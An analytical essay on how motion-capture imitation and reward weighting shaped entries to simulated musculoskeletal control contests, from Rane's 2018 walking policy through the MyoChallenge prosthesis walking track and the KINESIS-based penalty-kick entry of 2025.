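Rane's chapter in Kidziński and colleagues describes a small policy network with two layers of 312 units. Its inputs included the body's state relative to the pelvis, the requested velocity, and the difference between the requested and current velocity. It chose each muscle's excitation from a fixed set of levels. Rane trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update and learns only from newly collected experience.

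In the first phase, the reward at each step was

$$r_t=0.7\,r_t^{\text{imitation}}+0.3\,r_t^{\text{goal}}$$

which are also the weights in *DeepMimic*. The imitation term measured how close the model's joint angles and speeds were to the reference, so it seems to have had no counterpart to the terms for limb ends and centre of mass. The goal term measured agreement with the requested velocity. Rane describes both in words and leaves the formulas to his code.

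Rane had three clips, at 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second, and at each step used the one nearest to the requested speed as the reference. Peng and colleagues had instead scored the character against all of their clips and kept the highest result, so a policy told to walk fast could still earn reward for matching a slow walk. Rane's rule ties the reference to the requested speed, but the reference can change abruptly. When the request rises from 1.49 to 1.51 metres per second, the model has to match the fast clip instead of the middle one. Between switches, the two reward terms can target speeds up to 0.25 metres per second apart. For example, a request for 1.45 is paired with the 1.25 clip.

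Rane started each episode by putting the model into a state sampled from a randomly chosen clip. An animated character needs only a pose and speeds for this, but a muscle model also needs muscle lengths and activations, because a leg placed in mid-stride with slack muscles would begin to buckle before the policy could respond. Rane could take these from the states that computed muscle control had estimated.

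Rane left out the phase variable, a number from 0 to 1 that gives a *DeepMimic* policy its position in the reference clip. His reference still advanced one frame per step, so the reward depended on timing that the policy didn't receive as input. This can work because each episode starts with the body matched to the reference, and as long as the model stays close to the recording, its posture shows where in the stride it should be. Leaving the phase variable out also had an advantage, since Peng and colleagues list it among their method's limitations. It advances at a constant rate, so a character that stumbles can't take extra time to recover, and that fixed rate would have been a nuisance in a contest where the requested speed changes mid-walk.

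In the second phase Rane removed the imitation term and went on training with the goal term alone. The score rose slightly.

Rane later built on the combination of motion data and muscle modelling for clinical work. In one study from his doctoral thesis, *Prediction and control in human neuromusculoskeletal models*, he took controllers fitted to individual people, removed the constraint to move as recorded, and trained them further to reduce the load on the inner side of the knee, which is important in osteoarthritis. This produced new ways of walking. Eight people then tried to walk as their own model did, and six reduced the load. This result is much closer to what the competition's organisers wanted than a score for following a speed, and it depended on removing the constraint to follow the recording at the right point in training.

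### What 0.7 and 0.3 buy

Since the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can trade closeness to the recording for accuracy in speed at a fixed rate. A drop of 0.1 in the imitation term lowers the reward by $0.7\times0.1=0.07$, and the goal term has to rise by $0.07/0.3\approx0.23$ to offset it. A drop of 0.1 in the goal term can be offset by a rise of only 0.043 in the imitation term.

How much movement that represents depends on the formulas inside the two terms. With the formulas of Peng and colleagues, for example, if a model's six leg joints are each 10 degrees off and the errors grow to 13 degrees, the pose term alone lowers the imitation reward by 0.1. Offsetting that loss takes a gain of 0.23 in their reward for walking in a requested direction, which is $\exp(-2.5\,d^2)$, where $d$ is how far the speed falls short. That gain is equivalent to eliminating a shortfall of about a third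 of a metre per second. In the contest's own score, a steady speed error of that size lowers the total by a little over 100 points out of 10,000, while the extra three degrees at each joint have no effect.

Suppose instead that the goal term was the contest's reward for each step, divided by 10. Standing still at a requested 1.25 metres per second would then lose 0.16 of it compared with perfect walking. That is less than the 0.23 needed to offset a loss of 0.1 in the imitation term, so no improvement in speed could make up for that loss. The same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can therefore produce a moderate preference for the recorded gait or an almost absolute one. Rane reports that the choice of weights had an important effect on training.

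Under either version the odd gaits lose their appeal. Say that walking backwards earns the full goal term but only 0.2 for imitation, for a total of 0.44. A clumsy forward walk with 0.7 for imitation and 0.5 for the goal earns 0.64. (These are invented figures, but the order survives a good deal of tinkering.)

*DeepMimic* includes experiments in which the two terms pull against each other. The characters had to hit a randomly placed target, either with a spinning kick or by throwing a ball like a baseball pitcher. Peng and colleagues report how often they succeeded in 100 attempts:

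| | Both terms | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Copying the recording alone was a very poor way to do the task, because the recorded person had been aiming somewhere else. For the kick, the recording helped the policy find a good solution. For the throw, it lowered the success rate from 93 to 75 per cent, but the policy trained on the task alone ran to the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. Whether an actual throw is worth a drop of 18 percentage points depends on what the designer wants. The designer makes that choice by setting the reward weights, usually without knowing in advance how much the success rate will fall.

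### The score and the computing time

Rane's policy reached test scores above 9,700 after ten hours on a four-core desktop machine, or about 2.5 million simulated steps. Further training raised its score to 9,853, which placed seventh. Kidziński and colleagues list 100 CPU-hours (hours of work by one processor core) for Rane's entry and 130,000 for the entry that used the most in the top ten. The teams reported these figures themselves. Four cores running for ten hours make 40 CPU-hours, so more than half of Rane's computing probably went into the last 150 points.

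NNAISENSE also used PPO, but without recordings. It needed about 1.7 billion steps, several hundred times as many as the entry that used them, and finished 97 points higher. Rane's thesis reports a 900-fold improvement in sample efficiency for a framework of this kind over a related method that used reinforcement learning alone.

Aditya Bhatt's entry makes it doubtful that the recording cut the computation needed for training by a factor of hundreds. Bhatt used no human motion and came eighth with 9,852, one place and one point behind Rane. One of Bhatt's training runs took 2 million steps and levelled off around 9,850. It ran for 18 hours on 16 to 28 cores, or roughly 290 to 500 CPU-hours, and the final entry combined networks from more than one run. That is still several times Rane's total, but far below 130,000.

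Bhatt reduced the number of training steps by other means. The entry used DDPG, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas PPO discards it. Bhatt also relabelled the stored steps with made-up velocity requests, so that walking at one speed served as practice for many others. The recording seems to have brought PPO's step count level with DDPG's, even though PPO uses its data less efficiently. None of the entries described by Kidziński and colleagues combined Bhatt's methods with a recording, so it is unknown how much the two together would shorten training. Imitation alone doesn't guarantee short training, since the *DeepMimic* humanoid took 61 million samples to learn its walk.

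Rane reports that his policy did learn movements that none of the clips contained. It followed a continuous range of speeds, including some outside the range of the clips, and combined changes of speed with turns, although every clip showed walking in a straight line. Turning may have reduced the imitation reward only slightly, because a term that compares joint angles and speeds does not necessarily penalize a change of heading, and a gentle turn takes only small departures from the leg movements of a straight walk. Rane thought recordings of turns might have improved the result further, but he had none available during the competition.

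The policy lost 147 points out of 10,000, perhaps some of them at the start, where other teams also lost points. The contest began with the model at rest, but reference state initialisation had started its training episodes in mid-stride, so the policy may have had little practice at setting off. He gives no breakdown of the lost points that would confirm this.

### What happened when he took parts away

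Rane also trained versions that each lacked one ingredient, with three runs of each, and plotted the average scores. One version left out the extra clips and used only the one at 1.25 metres per second. He names the imitation term and reference state initialisation among the critical ingredients, and says that leaving out either led to "total decimation of performance". He doesn't name the extra clips as critical.

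According to the caption to his learning curves, agents trained without reference state initialisation "scored relatively well" by learning to stay still. This is compatible with the earlier remark that performance collapsed. The agents' walking collapsed, but their scores hardly reflected this because a model that stands still collects most of the contest's points. From the curves alone, these agents would look like mediocre walkers.

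This is the opposite of the *DeepMimic* result, in which the starting pose made no difference to walking. The likeliest reason is that the animated walker was rewarded only for matching a moving reference, so it gained nothing by standing still. Rane's model also earned a goal reward and, without the sampled starts, presumably began each episode at rest, the only posture in which it could earn reward by doing nothing. If it started in mid-stride at 1.25 metres per second, it would have to bring itself to a halt first. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the muscles and the amount of training, so this explanation remains a guess.

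The comparison without the imitation term shows only that PPO didn't find a good walk in the few training steps Rane used. NNAISENSE's PPO policies trained for far more steps and scored higher without any recording, so the recording was necessary for learning quickly but not for scoring well. Rane also didn't test the muscle states separately from the poses, so a reader who wants to copy the method can't tell whether the laborious muscle analysis was essential or whether joint angles and a rough guess at the activations would have been enough.

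Most importantly, the ablations measured the competition score, and the argument for using a recording is that this score doesn't capture how the body moves. Rane calls the resulting gait natural and lifelike, but he judged this by eye. He doesn't compare the final joint angles with the reference, with other walkers, or with the gaits of the reduced versions, or measure how far the gait drifted once the imitation term was gone. Looking natural is a weak test for a model meant to predict what an amputee's muscles will do, although an observer can tell a walk from a hop and the gait may well have been as good as he thought. Averages over three runs also would not show how often training produced something worse.

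A later student project had much less luck with similar ingredients. Surana, in *Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Physics-Based Musculoskeletal Transfemoral Model*, trained a muscle-driven model with a powered above-knee prosthesis, using PPO, a network of the same size as Rane's and a recording of an able-bodied walker. After 50,000 episodes the model still fell over in 0.7 seconds on average. The imitation reward was

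$$0.75\,e^{-2E_{\text{angle}}}+0.25\,e^{-0.1E_{\text{speed}}}$$

where each $E$ is a root-mean-square error over the joints. This is a forgiving formula. A model 20 degrees off at every joint keeps half of the angle reward, compared with 0.23 for six such joints under the *DeepMimic* pose term. When the joints failed to bend properly, Surana added a 20 per cent bonus for angles within 25 degrees of the recording, and also tried several weightings of the imitation reward against a reward for the position of the pelvis. Neither got the model walking. The erratic forces from the prosthesis's motors may also be to blame. A second learning algorithm kept the model up for 2.0 seconds, nearly three times as long. Its hips, knees and ankles were on average 21 degrees away from the recording, the same as before.

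## Imitation in the MyoChallenge walking and chase tracks, 2023 and 2024

The entry that won MyoChallenge's walking track in 2024 had much the same components as Surana's unsuccessful project, but its motion data came from 120 people. The organisers, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), conclude from this entry in *MyoChallenge 2024* that a small amount of human motion data simplifies the control problem so much that it removes "the need for reward engineering", the design and tuning of reward terms by hand. If they are right, recordings of human motion can replace formulas like the one that let the Dancer and the Jumper score so well in 2018.

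### Chase tag in 2023

The previous year's contest is little help in testing this. Its model had two intact legs with 80 muscles, and it had to chase or evade an opponent in an arena 12 metres square. MyoSuite describes a first phase that required little generalisation and served as a qualifier, and a second phase that tested generalisation and decided the ranking. These are the points of the top three teams in each phase:

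| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| GaitNet | 0.980 | 0.636 |
| MSKBioDyn | 0.612 | 0.202 |
| Lattice | 0.490 | not in top three |
| CarbonSiliconAI | not in top three | 0.091 |

The unrounded figures correspond to whole numbers of trials out of 49 in the first phase and 99 in the second, so the points are probably the share of trials a team won. If so, GaitNet won 48 trials in the first phase and 63 in the second, while MSKBioDyn won 30 and then 20.

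The results page doesn't describe how either team trained. GaitNet's name resembles *Generative GaitNet*, a 2022 controller for simulated walking. Jungnam Park, the first author of *Generative GaitNet*, also co-wrote the organisers' paper on the 2023 contest, according to the references in Wang and colleagues' account of the 2025 contest. A connection is therefore likely, but the similar name and shared author don't establish what data the chase-tag policy learned from.

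GaitNet also did well in the same year's manipulation track, in which a simulated arm and hand picked up and moved objects and recordings of walking would have been useless. It came first in the opening phase and second in the deciding one. The team could evidently train good muscle controllers without any gait data, so its win at chase tag isn't evidence for imitation.

### A prosthesis outside the policy's control

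For 2024 the organisers removed one of the model's legs above the knee and replaced it with a simulation of the Open Source Leg, a research prosthesis with motors at the knee and ankle. The model kept 54 muscles, which leaves 14 in the stump if the intact leg has its usual 40.

The policy controls only the muscles, not the prosthetic motors, and it doesn't receive the angles or speeds of the prosthetic joints. The organisers did this for realism, since people who lose a leg have to learn to walk with a device that has its own controller. The policy does receive the force between the stump and the socket, as three numbers. If the prosthetic knee is straight at one moment and bent at another while the rest of the body is in the same position, the socket force may be the only input that distinguishes the two.

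A small program called a state machine runs the prosthesis. It divides each stride into early stance, late stance, early swing and late swing, and moves from one to the next when the load on the leg or the angle or speed of a joint crosses a threshold. Within each part of the stride, the motors behave like a damped spring:

$$\tau = k\,(\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta)-b\,\dot\theta$$

The torque $\tau$ pulls the joint from its current angle $\theta$ towards a target angle. The stiffness $k$ sets how hard it pulls, and the damping $b$ resists fast movement. During stance the knee must be stiff enough to carry the body, and during swing the target angle must bend it enough for the foot to clear the ground.

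In MyoSuite, teams were expected to adjust these settings. Each part of the stride has a stiffness, a damping and a target angle for both the knee and the ankle, which makes 24 numbers for the whole stride. Teams could upload four such sets, or 96 numbers excluding the thresholds, and switch between them during a walk, for example when the model reached stairs.

The practice course had 20 metres of flat ground followed by 80 metres of increasingly difficult terrain, and the evaluation course was similar. The policy received a code for the type of ground (flat, hilly, rough or stairs) and a ten-by-ten grid of ground heights around the body. Controllers that walked at least 20 metres without falling were ranked by average distance. In later slides, Wang and colleagues drop the time and pain criteria and leave muscular effort as the only tie-breaker.

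Average distance depends mostly on how often the model falls. A model that takes 0.7-metre steps and has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each one will cover about 53 metres on average. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it will cover about 93 metres. Hopping would not have lowered the score of the Jumper of 2018 on this measure, provided it could hop up a flight of stairs.

### MSKBioDyn's 120 walkers

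MSKBioDyn, which had finished second at chase tag, won. Its members were Gunwoo Park, Beomsoo Shin and Jonghyun Park, three doctoral students from a biomechanics laboratory at KAIST, a university in South Korea. KAIST reports that they came first among 54 teams, but that number seems to cover the whole contest, including a separate track for arms and hands.

According to Wang and colleagues, the winning entry used the full-body movements of 120 people walking in various styles on flat ground, stairs and slopes. They don't name the dataset, but it was very probably Gait120, which has the same number of people and the same kinds of ground. KAIST's description of the laboratory's research also lists Gait120 among the datasets the laboratory has released.

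If so, whether this was "a small amount" of data depends on the comparison. At one to two seconds each, Gait120's 6,882 movement cycles would last two to four hours, which is more than the clips behind KINESIS and far more than Rane's single walk. But some of those cycles show people sitting down or standing up, and the team may have used only a fraction of the rest.

The data match the course much better than Rane's did. A recording of someone climbing stairs contains the high knee lift that a policy would otherwise have to learn by tripping over the first step many times. But three gaps remain.

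First, the dataset has no rough ground. Wang and colleagues say that imitation produced ways of walking that generalise to "unseen terrains and tasks", and a policy that crosses rough ground after imitating people on smooth surfaces would be an example. But "unseen" could mean absent from the recordings or absent from all of the policy's training. Every team had access to the practice course, so a policy could have trained on plenty of rough ground that never appeared in its recordings. Coping with such ground would then show that the recorded gait was a good starting point for further learning, but not that the policy could handle ground it had never trained on.

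The people in Gait120 were also healthy men with two working legs, so the data contain no example of walking with a motorised knee. The third gap is in the force-plate measurements, which a catalogue entry for the dataset, *Gait120* (2026), lists only for level walking, sitting down and standing up. On stairs and slopes, a team could compare the model's pose with a person's but would have no measured ground forces to compare or to use in the kind of muscle analysis that Rane carried out.

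### How much reward design is left

The organisers' case for motion data rests on two difficulties. The first is search, because random commands to 54 muscles almost never produce a step. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which commands led to a good or bad result. Suppose the policy sends each muscle 100 commands a second and the model falls after three seconds. A reward for distance gives one low number for all 16,200 muscle commands, with little indication of which ones caused the fall. A reward for matching a recording, however, drops as soon as the knee bends too late.

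That is a strong argument for using recordings, but someone still has to design the reward by defining what counts as matching. The imitation reward in *DeepMimic* has four weights and four error scales, and two more weights balance it against the task reward. Surana also had a recording, and several attempts at tuning the reward still failed.

In their summary of the winning entry, Wang and colleagues name the data but give no reward terms, weights, rule for choosing clips or training stages. How much design work MSKBioDyn did is therefore unknown, but the course requires any team that rewards closeness to a recording to make several decisions.

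The prosthetic knee and ankle are the most awkward joints to imitate. If the reward compares them with the recorded joints, the policy loses reward for errors it can influence only indirectly, through the muscles of the stump. Under the *DeepMimic* formula, those errors would also shrink the reward for improving the other joints, as with the prosthetic ankle in 2018. If the reward leaves them out, it doesn't measure half of the walking movement below the hips, and the policy could drag the prosthesis behind it. A team could also tune the state machine until the prosthetic knee moves roughly as the recorded one did. That may reduce the conflict, but it is a different kind of design work and involves setting up to 96 numbers.

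The team must then choose which clip the model imitates. A simple rule is to follow the terrain code, switching to a stair recording when the code changes to stairs. But the code could change mid-stride, and the new clip may begin with the other foot forward, so the team needs to align the two clips or pause the imitation reward while the model adjusts. If the team rewards the policy for matching whichever clip is closest, as Peng and colleagues did, the model can earn imitation reward for level walking while it stumbles into the stairs.

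The recorded ground also differs from the simulated ground. Say that each recorded stair was 17 centimetres high and each simulated one is 10. After two stairs, the reference is 14 centimetres too high. With the *DeepMimic* term for hands and feet, an error of that size at both feet reduces the term to 0.21, even if the model is climbing perfectly well. Comparing joint angles alone avoids the accumulated error in height, but the policy still earns most by lifting its feet for stairs that aren't there. (This is much less harmful than not lifting them enough.)

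In 2018 an episode ended in failure when the model's pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres. A model whose pelvis is normally 0.95 metres above the ground would break that rule by walking down three 17-centimetre stairs. The limit has to change with the height of the ground or of the reference motion, and be loose enough to allow stumbles the model could recover from.

The team also needs to reward progress along the course, unless matching the recorded speed is enough. The recordings give a walking speed for each kind of ground, but they don't show the best speed for an amputee model that must avoid falling for 100 metres. A stronger reward for progress may make the model faster but also make it fall more often, while a stronger imitation reward may hold it to a pace that suited someone with two legs.

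Some imitation methods avoid part of this work by training a second network to distinguish recorded movement from simulated movement and rewarding the policy when that network fails. The designer then doesn't need an error scale for every joint or a clip that matches each moment, but still has to choose the recordings, the features that the second network compares and the weight of the task reward. If those features included the prosthetic leg, the network would easily distinguish it from a human leg.

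A more modest version of the organisers' claim seems right. Suitable recordings can describe a gait, so nobody has to write terms for how far the knee should bend, how wide the steps should be or when the heel should leave the ground. Such terms are hard to write well. Designers still have to specify how strictly the policy should follow the recordings and what it should do where they don't fit.

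After the 2025 contest, the organisers, Wang and colleagues, wrote that no single algorithm or reward formula had worked for these high-dimensional bodies without adjustment. They listed imitation learning and reward shaping as ideas that remained useful but needed adapting to the new tasks. In that year's table tennis track, one team found that rewards for tracking a target at every step could teach the model to hit the ball without returning it properly. The targets came from a model of the ball's flight, not from human recordings, but imitation has the same problem, because a policy can follow a dense reward closely and still fail at the task.

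### What the 2024 ranking can't separate

Wang and colleagues report that the contest's best algorithms did ten times better than the organisers' baseline. They credit imitation learning, muscle synergies (groups of muscles that the policy drives together) and model-based reinforcement learning, in which the policy also learns to predict the effects of its actions. The factor of ten covers several teams and two tracks, so it doesn't measure the effect of imitation. If it applies to walking distance, the baseline managed at most 10 metres of the 100-metre course and would have failed the 20-metre requirement. Beating that baseline tenfold is an achievement, but the comparison doesn't show how a well-tuned policy trained without recordings would have done.

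MSKBioDyn's rise from second place in 2023 to first in 2024 doesn't show that imitation improved its results. The task changed completely between the two years, and GaitNet, which had beaten it at chase tag, isn't among the 2024 award winners. According to KAIST, the laboratory trains neural controllers for models with up to 150 muscles and tests them on slippery and uneven ground not included in their training. It has also studied how spinal reflexes keep simulated walkers upright after sudden disturbances. With that experience, the team might have done well on the 2024 course with a different reward.

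To isolate the effect of the recordings, someone would have to retrain the winning network without the imitation reward, keeping the prosthesis settings and the amount of training the same. Rane's tests without the imitation term were a small version of this. Removing only the stair recordings would also be useful on the 2024 course. If the policy still learned to climb stairs, the benefit would have come mainly from starting with a stable human walk, and a single recording like Rane's might have been enough.

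Two other teams won awards that may be relevant to walking. One of them, LNSGroup from Tsinghua University, won the student award, but student teams from either track could win it. Members of the group had earlier developed DynSyn, a method based on muscle synergies, which Wang and colleagues count among the successful approaches of previous challenges. Synergies reduce the number of things the policy has to control, which addresses the same search problem that recordings do.

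The physiological award went to LocoUSCD from the University of California, San Diego, rather than to the team that had imitated 120 people. Nicklas Hansen, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is known for model-based reinforcement learning, so LocoUSCD may have used it. The organisers list the method but don't link it to a team.

MyoChallenge (2024), the contest's own page, describes the prize as going to the best-scoring team that could do the running task with the highest physiological measure. It does not specify how much distance counted or which measure the judges used. The judges may also have preferred to spread the prizes among several teams. The award is therefore only weak evidence that LocoUSCD's model used its body better than MSKBioDyn's.

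That result would not be surprising, though. The contest's documentation treats two quantities as physiological: torque from joints forced past their range, and total muscle activation. Copying a healthy walker's joint angles should keep this torque low, at least in the intact leg, because the recorded joints stayed within their range. But it doesn't prevent high muscle activation, because opposing muscles can pull against each other without changing the movement.

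## Starting from a policy trained on human motion: the 2025 soccer entry

Servette MyoClub, from the Swiss university EPFL, was the only team to score in MyoChallenge's 2025 penalty kick. The team had no recordings of anyone kicking a ball, so it started with a policy that had learned to walk and run by imitating people, then trained it to reach the ball and kick it. In 2018 Rane had combined imitation and the task in one reward. Pretraining separates them into two stages. The policy first learns only to reproduce many recordings, then learns a task without a recording to follow, which researchers call fine-tuning.

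Starting from a policy pretrained on human motion avoids having to weigh imitation against the task, and the same policy can serve several tasks. But the new reward has no term to keep the gait human-like during fine-tuning.

### How KINESIS learned to walk

The pretrained policy was KINESIS, and two of its three authors were on the Servette team. Simos and colleagues split their 1.8 hours of walking and running into 946 clips for training and 108 for testing. They trained separate policies for three bodies: legs with 80 muscles, the same legs with six added abdominal muscles, and legs with a detailed back, with 290 muscles in all. Thirty times a second, the policy receives the body's state and the next pose in the recording, and returns a command for each muscle. Because the next pose is an input, the policy can attempt to follow clips that were not used in training.

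The reward at each step is

$$r=w_1e^{-200\sum_i\lVert p_i-\hat p_i\rVert^2}+w_2e^{-5\sum_i\lVert v_i-\hat v_i\rVert^2}-w_3\big(\lVert m\rVert_1+\lVert m\rVert_2\big)+w_4e^{-3(\theta_f^2+\theta_s^2)}$$

Here $p_i$ and $v_i$ are the positions and velocities of the tracked points on the body, and hats mark the recorded values. The third term penalises the muscle activations $m$ through their sum and the square root of their summed squares. The last term rewards an upright pelvis, where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_s$ are its forward and sideways tilt. For the 290-muscle body, Simos and colleagues give weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Wang and colleagues describe the soccer entry with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the weights for the 80-muscle legs.

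If one ankle is 5 centimetres out of place and everything else matches, the position term falls to 0.61. At 10 centimetres it falls to 0.14.

The printed formula can't be exactly what the team ran. If all 290 muscles worked at a tenth of their maximum, the third term would subtract about 6 points per step, while perfect tracking adds only 0.8. The model would get the most reward by ending the episode as soon as possible. The code presumably averages over the muscles, and perhaps over the tracked points too, so it is a better starting point for rebuilding KINESIS.

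Each training episode starts at a random frame of a random clip and ends early if any tracked point strays more than 15 centimetres from the recording. The learning algorithm is PPO, which Rane also used.

Some clips are harder than others, and what a network learns for a U-turn may conflict with what it needs for walking straight. Simos and colleagues therefore trained several networks, called experts, without deciding in advance which movements were hard. The first trained on all 946 clips until its success rate stopped rising. They then collected the clips it still failed on, copied its weights into a new network, and trained the copy on those clips alone. They repeated this until no failures were left, which took three experts for each body.

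A smaller network, the gate, selects which expert drives the muscles at each step. It gives each expert a probability and samples one according to those probabilities. The gate was trained on all the clips while the experts' weights stayed fixed.

The results are averages over three test runs:

| Body | Muscles | Success on training clips | Success on new clips | Position error on new clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
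| Legs | 80 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 43 mm |
| Legs and abdomen | 86 | 96.5% | 95.7% | 44 mm |
| Legs and back | 290 | 97.0% | 96.9% | 43 mm |

For the largest body, the 96.9 per cent success rate means ten failures in 324 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the tracked points stayed within half a metre of the recording on average. A model walking out of step with the recording might meet this loose limit, so the average error of about 4 centimetres is better evidence of close tracking.

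The policy did as well on new clips as on its training clips, so it hadn't simply memorised them. But the new clips came from the same collection and covered the same five kinds of movement. They test whether KINESIS can follow another walk or another turn, and no more than that. (Simos and colleagues also compared its muscle activity with recordings from people's muscles, which it had not trained to match.)

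A policy controlling 290 muscles was no harder to train than one controlling 80. A large number of muscles seems manageable when the reward compares the body with a recording of human motion at every step.

### From walking to kicking

The penalty-kick model has 80 leg muscles, 210 trunk muscles and no arms. It starts behind the ball, facing a full-sized goal, and succeeds if the whole ball ends up in the net. For this task the team dropped the gate and used a single expert, which Wang and colleagues call Expert 1 and describe as specialised in walking forwards. (Simos and colleagues say they fine-tuned the second expert, which is the same one if the numbering starts at zero.)

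Expert 1 had trained for 10,000 epochs. In each epoch, 128 copies of the simulation together collected 51,200 steps, and PPO then updated the network. The total was 512 million steps, or nearly 200 days of movement at 30 steps a second.

The first fine-tuning stage taught it to walk to a chosen spot. The network still expected a target pose as input, and there was no longer a recording to supply one. The team set the target for the pelvis to the chosen spot and the targets for all the other body parts to wherever those parts already were. As far as its inputs were concerned, only the pelvis was out of place. The team then replaced the position and velocity terms of the imitation reward with

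$$r_{\text{track}}=\delta_{t-1}-\delta_t,\qquad r_{\text{success}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\delta_t<0.1\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the distance in metres from the pelvis to the spot. The first term adds up to the distance covered, however long the walk takes. The second pays for every step the model spends within 10 centimetres of the spot. Simos and colleagues weight them by 0.8 and 20. A model that walks one metre in two seconds of a five-second episode therefore collects less than 1 point for the walk and about 1,800 for standing at the spot afterwards. That is a strong incentive to arrive early, by any means.

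Wang and colleagues write that this reward makes the policy walk to the target while keeping a natural gait. The natural gait has to come mainly from the pretrained weights, however, because neither term depends on how the legs move and the penalty on muscle activity does not specifically discourage limping. Simos and colleagues report that the gait stayed realistic and that the model learned side steps and diagonal backward steps that were absent from pretraining.

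The team drew spots from a square of two by two metres until the policy could reach all of it. They then moved the model to the penalty-kick environment, put the target at the ball, and rewarded the ball's speed:

$$r_{\text{kick}}=\begin{cases}v_x&\text{if }v_x\ge 0.01\text{ and }v_x\ge|v_y|\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_x$ is the ball's speed towards the goal and $v_y$ is its sideways speed, both in metres per second. The published formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Shots more than 45 degrees off the goal direction earn no reward. For example, a ball moving at 5 metres per second forwards and 4 sideways earns 5 points, but with the same forward speed and 6 sideways it earns nothing.

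The team says this encourages the hardest possible kick, but the incentive may be modest. If the policy collects the reward at every step until the ball reaches a net 10 metres away, shots at 5 and 10 metres per second both earn 300 points, the first from 5 points for 60 steps and the second from 10 points for 30 steps. KINESIS discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, which makes the faster shot's total about 15 per cent higher. The team also mentions a reward for scoring, but a slow goal may earn as much of it as a fast one.

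The resulting policy walked up to the ball and kicked it reliably. It had trained without noise in its joint angles and with only small changes in starting position. It scored on about 25 per cent of its kicks in the competition's evaluation setting.

### Copying the policy into a student

The team couldn't submit this policy because its inputs differed from those the competition's environment supplies. KINESIS takes 453 numbers in a fixed order, including the target pose. The environment's inputs include joint angles, the ball's position, and muscle lengths and forces. So the team trained a second network, the student, to produce the same muscle commands from the competition's inputs, with the kicking policy as its teacher.

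First, the team ran the teacher in the competition's environment, with random starting positions and noise in its joint angles, and kept only the episodes in which the kick succeeded. At each step they stored both sets of inputs and the teacher's commands. The student then learned from this data by ordinary behaviour cloning.

In the next stage, on-policy behaviour cloning, the student controls the body so that its small errors don't compound. At every step, the simulator computes the student's and the teacher's inputs from the same state. Each policy produces commands from its own inputs, but only the student's commands move the body. The student's weights are then adjusted to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of commands.

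DAgger works in much the same way as on-policy cloning, but keeps every batch and retrains on the growing collection instead of discarding each batch after use. In *Arnold*, An, Chiappa and colleagues (2025) used on-policy cloning to combine policies for 14 tasks into a single network, and compared it with ordinary cloning from stored examples. In their walking task, where the teacher was a KINESIS policy with 80 leg muscles, the network trained by ordinary cloning spent only 7.1 per cent as much time at the target as the teacher did, compared with 91.4 per cent for on-policy cloning. The gap was much smaller on a task of picking up and moving objects by hand, where ordinary cloning scored 86.1 per cent and on-policy cloning 99.1 per cent. Ordinary cloning probably does worse at walking because a model that has fallen over can't carry on.

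Servette's teacher was a network that could label any state immediately and had learned to move the body with muscles alone. When Rane tried cloning in 2018, he had only the output of computed muscle control to work from.

After on-policy cloning, the student scored from 34 per cent of its kicks, 9 percentage points more than its teacher. The team suggests that the noise in training or the competition's inputs may have helped. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.4 standard errors if each figure comes from 100 kicks.

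Finally, the team trained the student by reinforcement learning with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda_{\text{BC}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$$

The first part improves the task reward, and the second penalises departures from the teacher's commands. The team also considered smaller policy updates and a lower learning rate, again to preserve the walking the policy had learned. After 100,000 steps, the scoring rate was still about 34 per cent, but the policy used substantially less energy. The team concludes that this stage mainly improves efficiency. But 100,000 steps is only about two epochs of KINESIS training, so the result doesn't show how longer training would have affected the score.

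### From 100 per cent to 32

In the contest's first phase, Servette MyoClub scored from all its penalties. The only other ranked team, Ligament Legends, scored from none, so it missed the 10 per cent needed to advance. Servette played the second phase alone and scored 32 per cent over 100 trials. Wang and colleagues list these conditions:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2, practice | Phase 2, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
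| Range of starting distances | none | 1 m | 2.5 m |
| Sideways shift at the start | none | up to 1 m | up to 2.5 m |
| Noise in starting joint angles | none | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Keeper stands still | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Keeper moves at random | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Keeper follows the ball | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| Keeper's speed | none | 1–5 m/s | 3.5–5.5 m/s |
| Time limit | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |

The first-phase trials were practically identical, although MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2025 Documentations* list a small variation in starting position. A policy that scored once would therefore score nearly every time, so the 100 per cent is closer to one successful kick repeated than to a hundred separate successes. Likewise, the other team's failures are closer to one failure repeated. The second phase is a better test of the controller. Its 32 per cent, measured over 100 trials, has an uncertainty of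 roughly 9 percentage points either way.

A keeper that starts level with the ball and follows it can stay in front of any shot that moves sideways more slowly than it does. Keepers that follow the ball appear in 45 per cent of trials, and they would stop a gentle kick in most of those. But this can't explain all the misses, because a policy that lost all of those trials and won the rest would have scored 55 per cent.

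Aiming was another weakness. The team says the policy couldn't choose the open side of the goal because its inputs didn't include the goalkeeper's state. The documentation doesn't list the goalkeeper's position among the inputs, but the organisers' later paper does. Shots towards the corners did appear in training without a specific reward for them. The team attributes this partly to starting positions off to one side and to the goalkeeper's random movement.

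Effort rose 42 per cent, from 0.9265 in the first phase to 1.3174 in the second. Wang and colleagues define it as mean squared activation, but a mean of squares can't exceed 1 if activation is capped at 1, so the calculation must include a sum somewhere. The figures are therefore only useful for comparison. Longer approaches and more balance corrections could account for the rise. Low effort means little without success at the task, since Ligament Legends recorded an effort of 0.2393 while scoring no goals.

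### What pretraining contributed

KINESIS walked to the ball and touched it before any training on the soccer task, so it had already learned much of the necessary balance and walking in pretraining. According to Wang and colleagues, a policy trained from random weights with the same kicking reward failed entirely.

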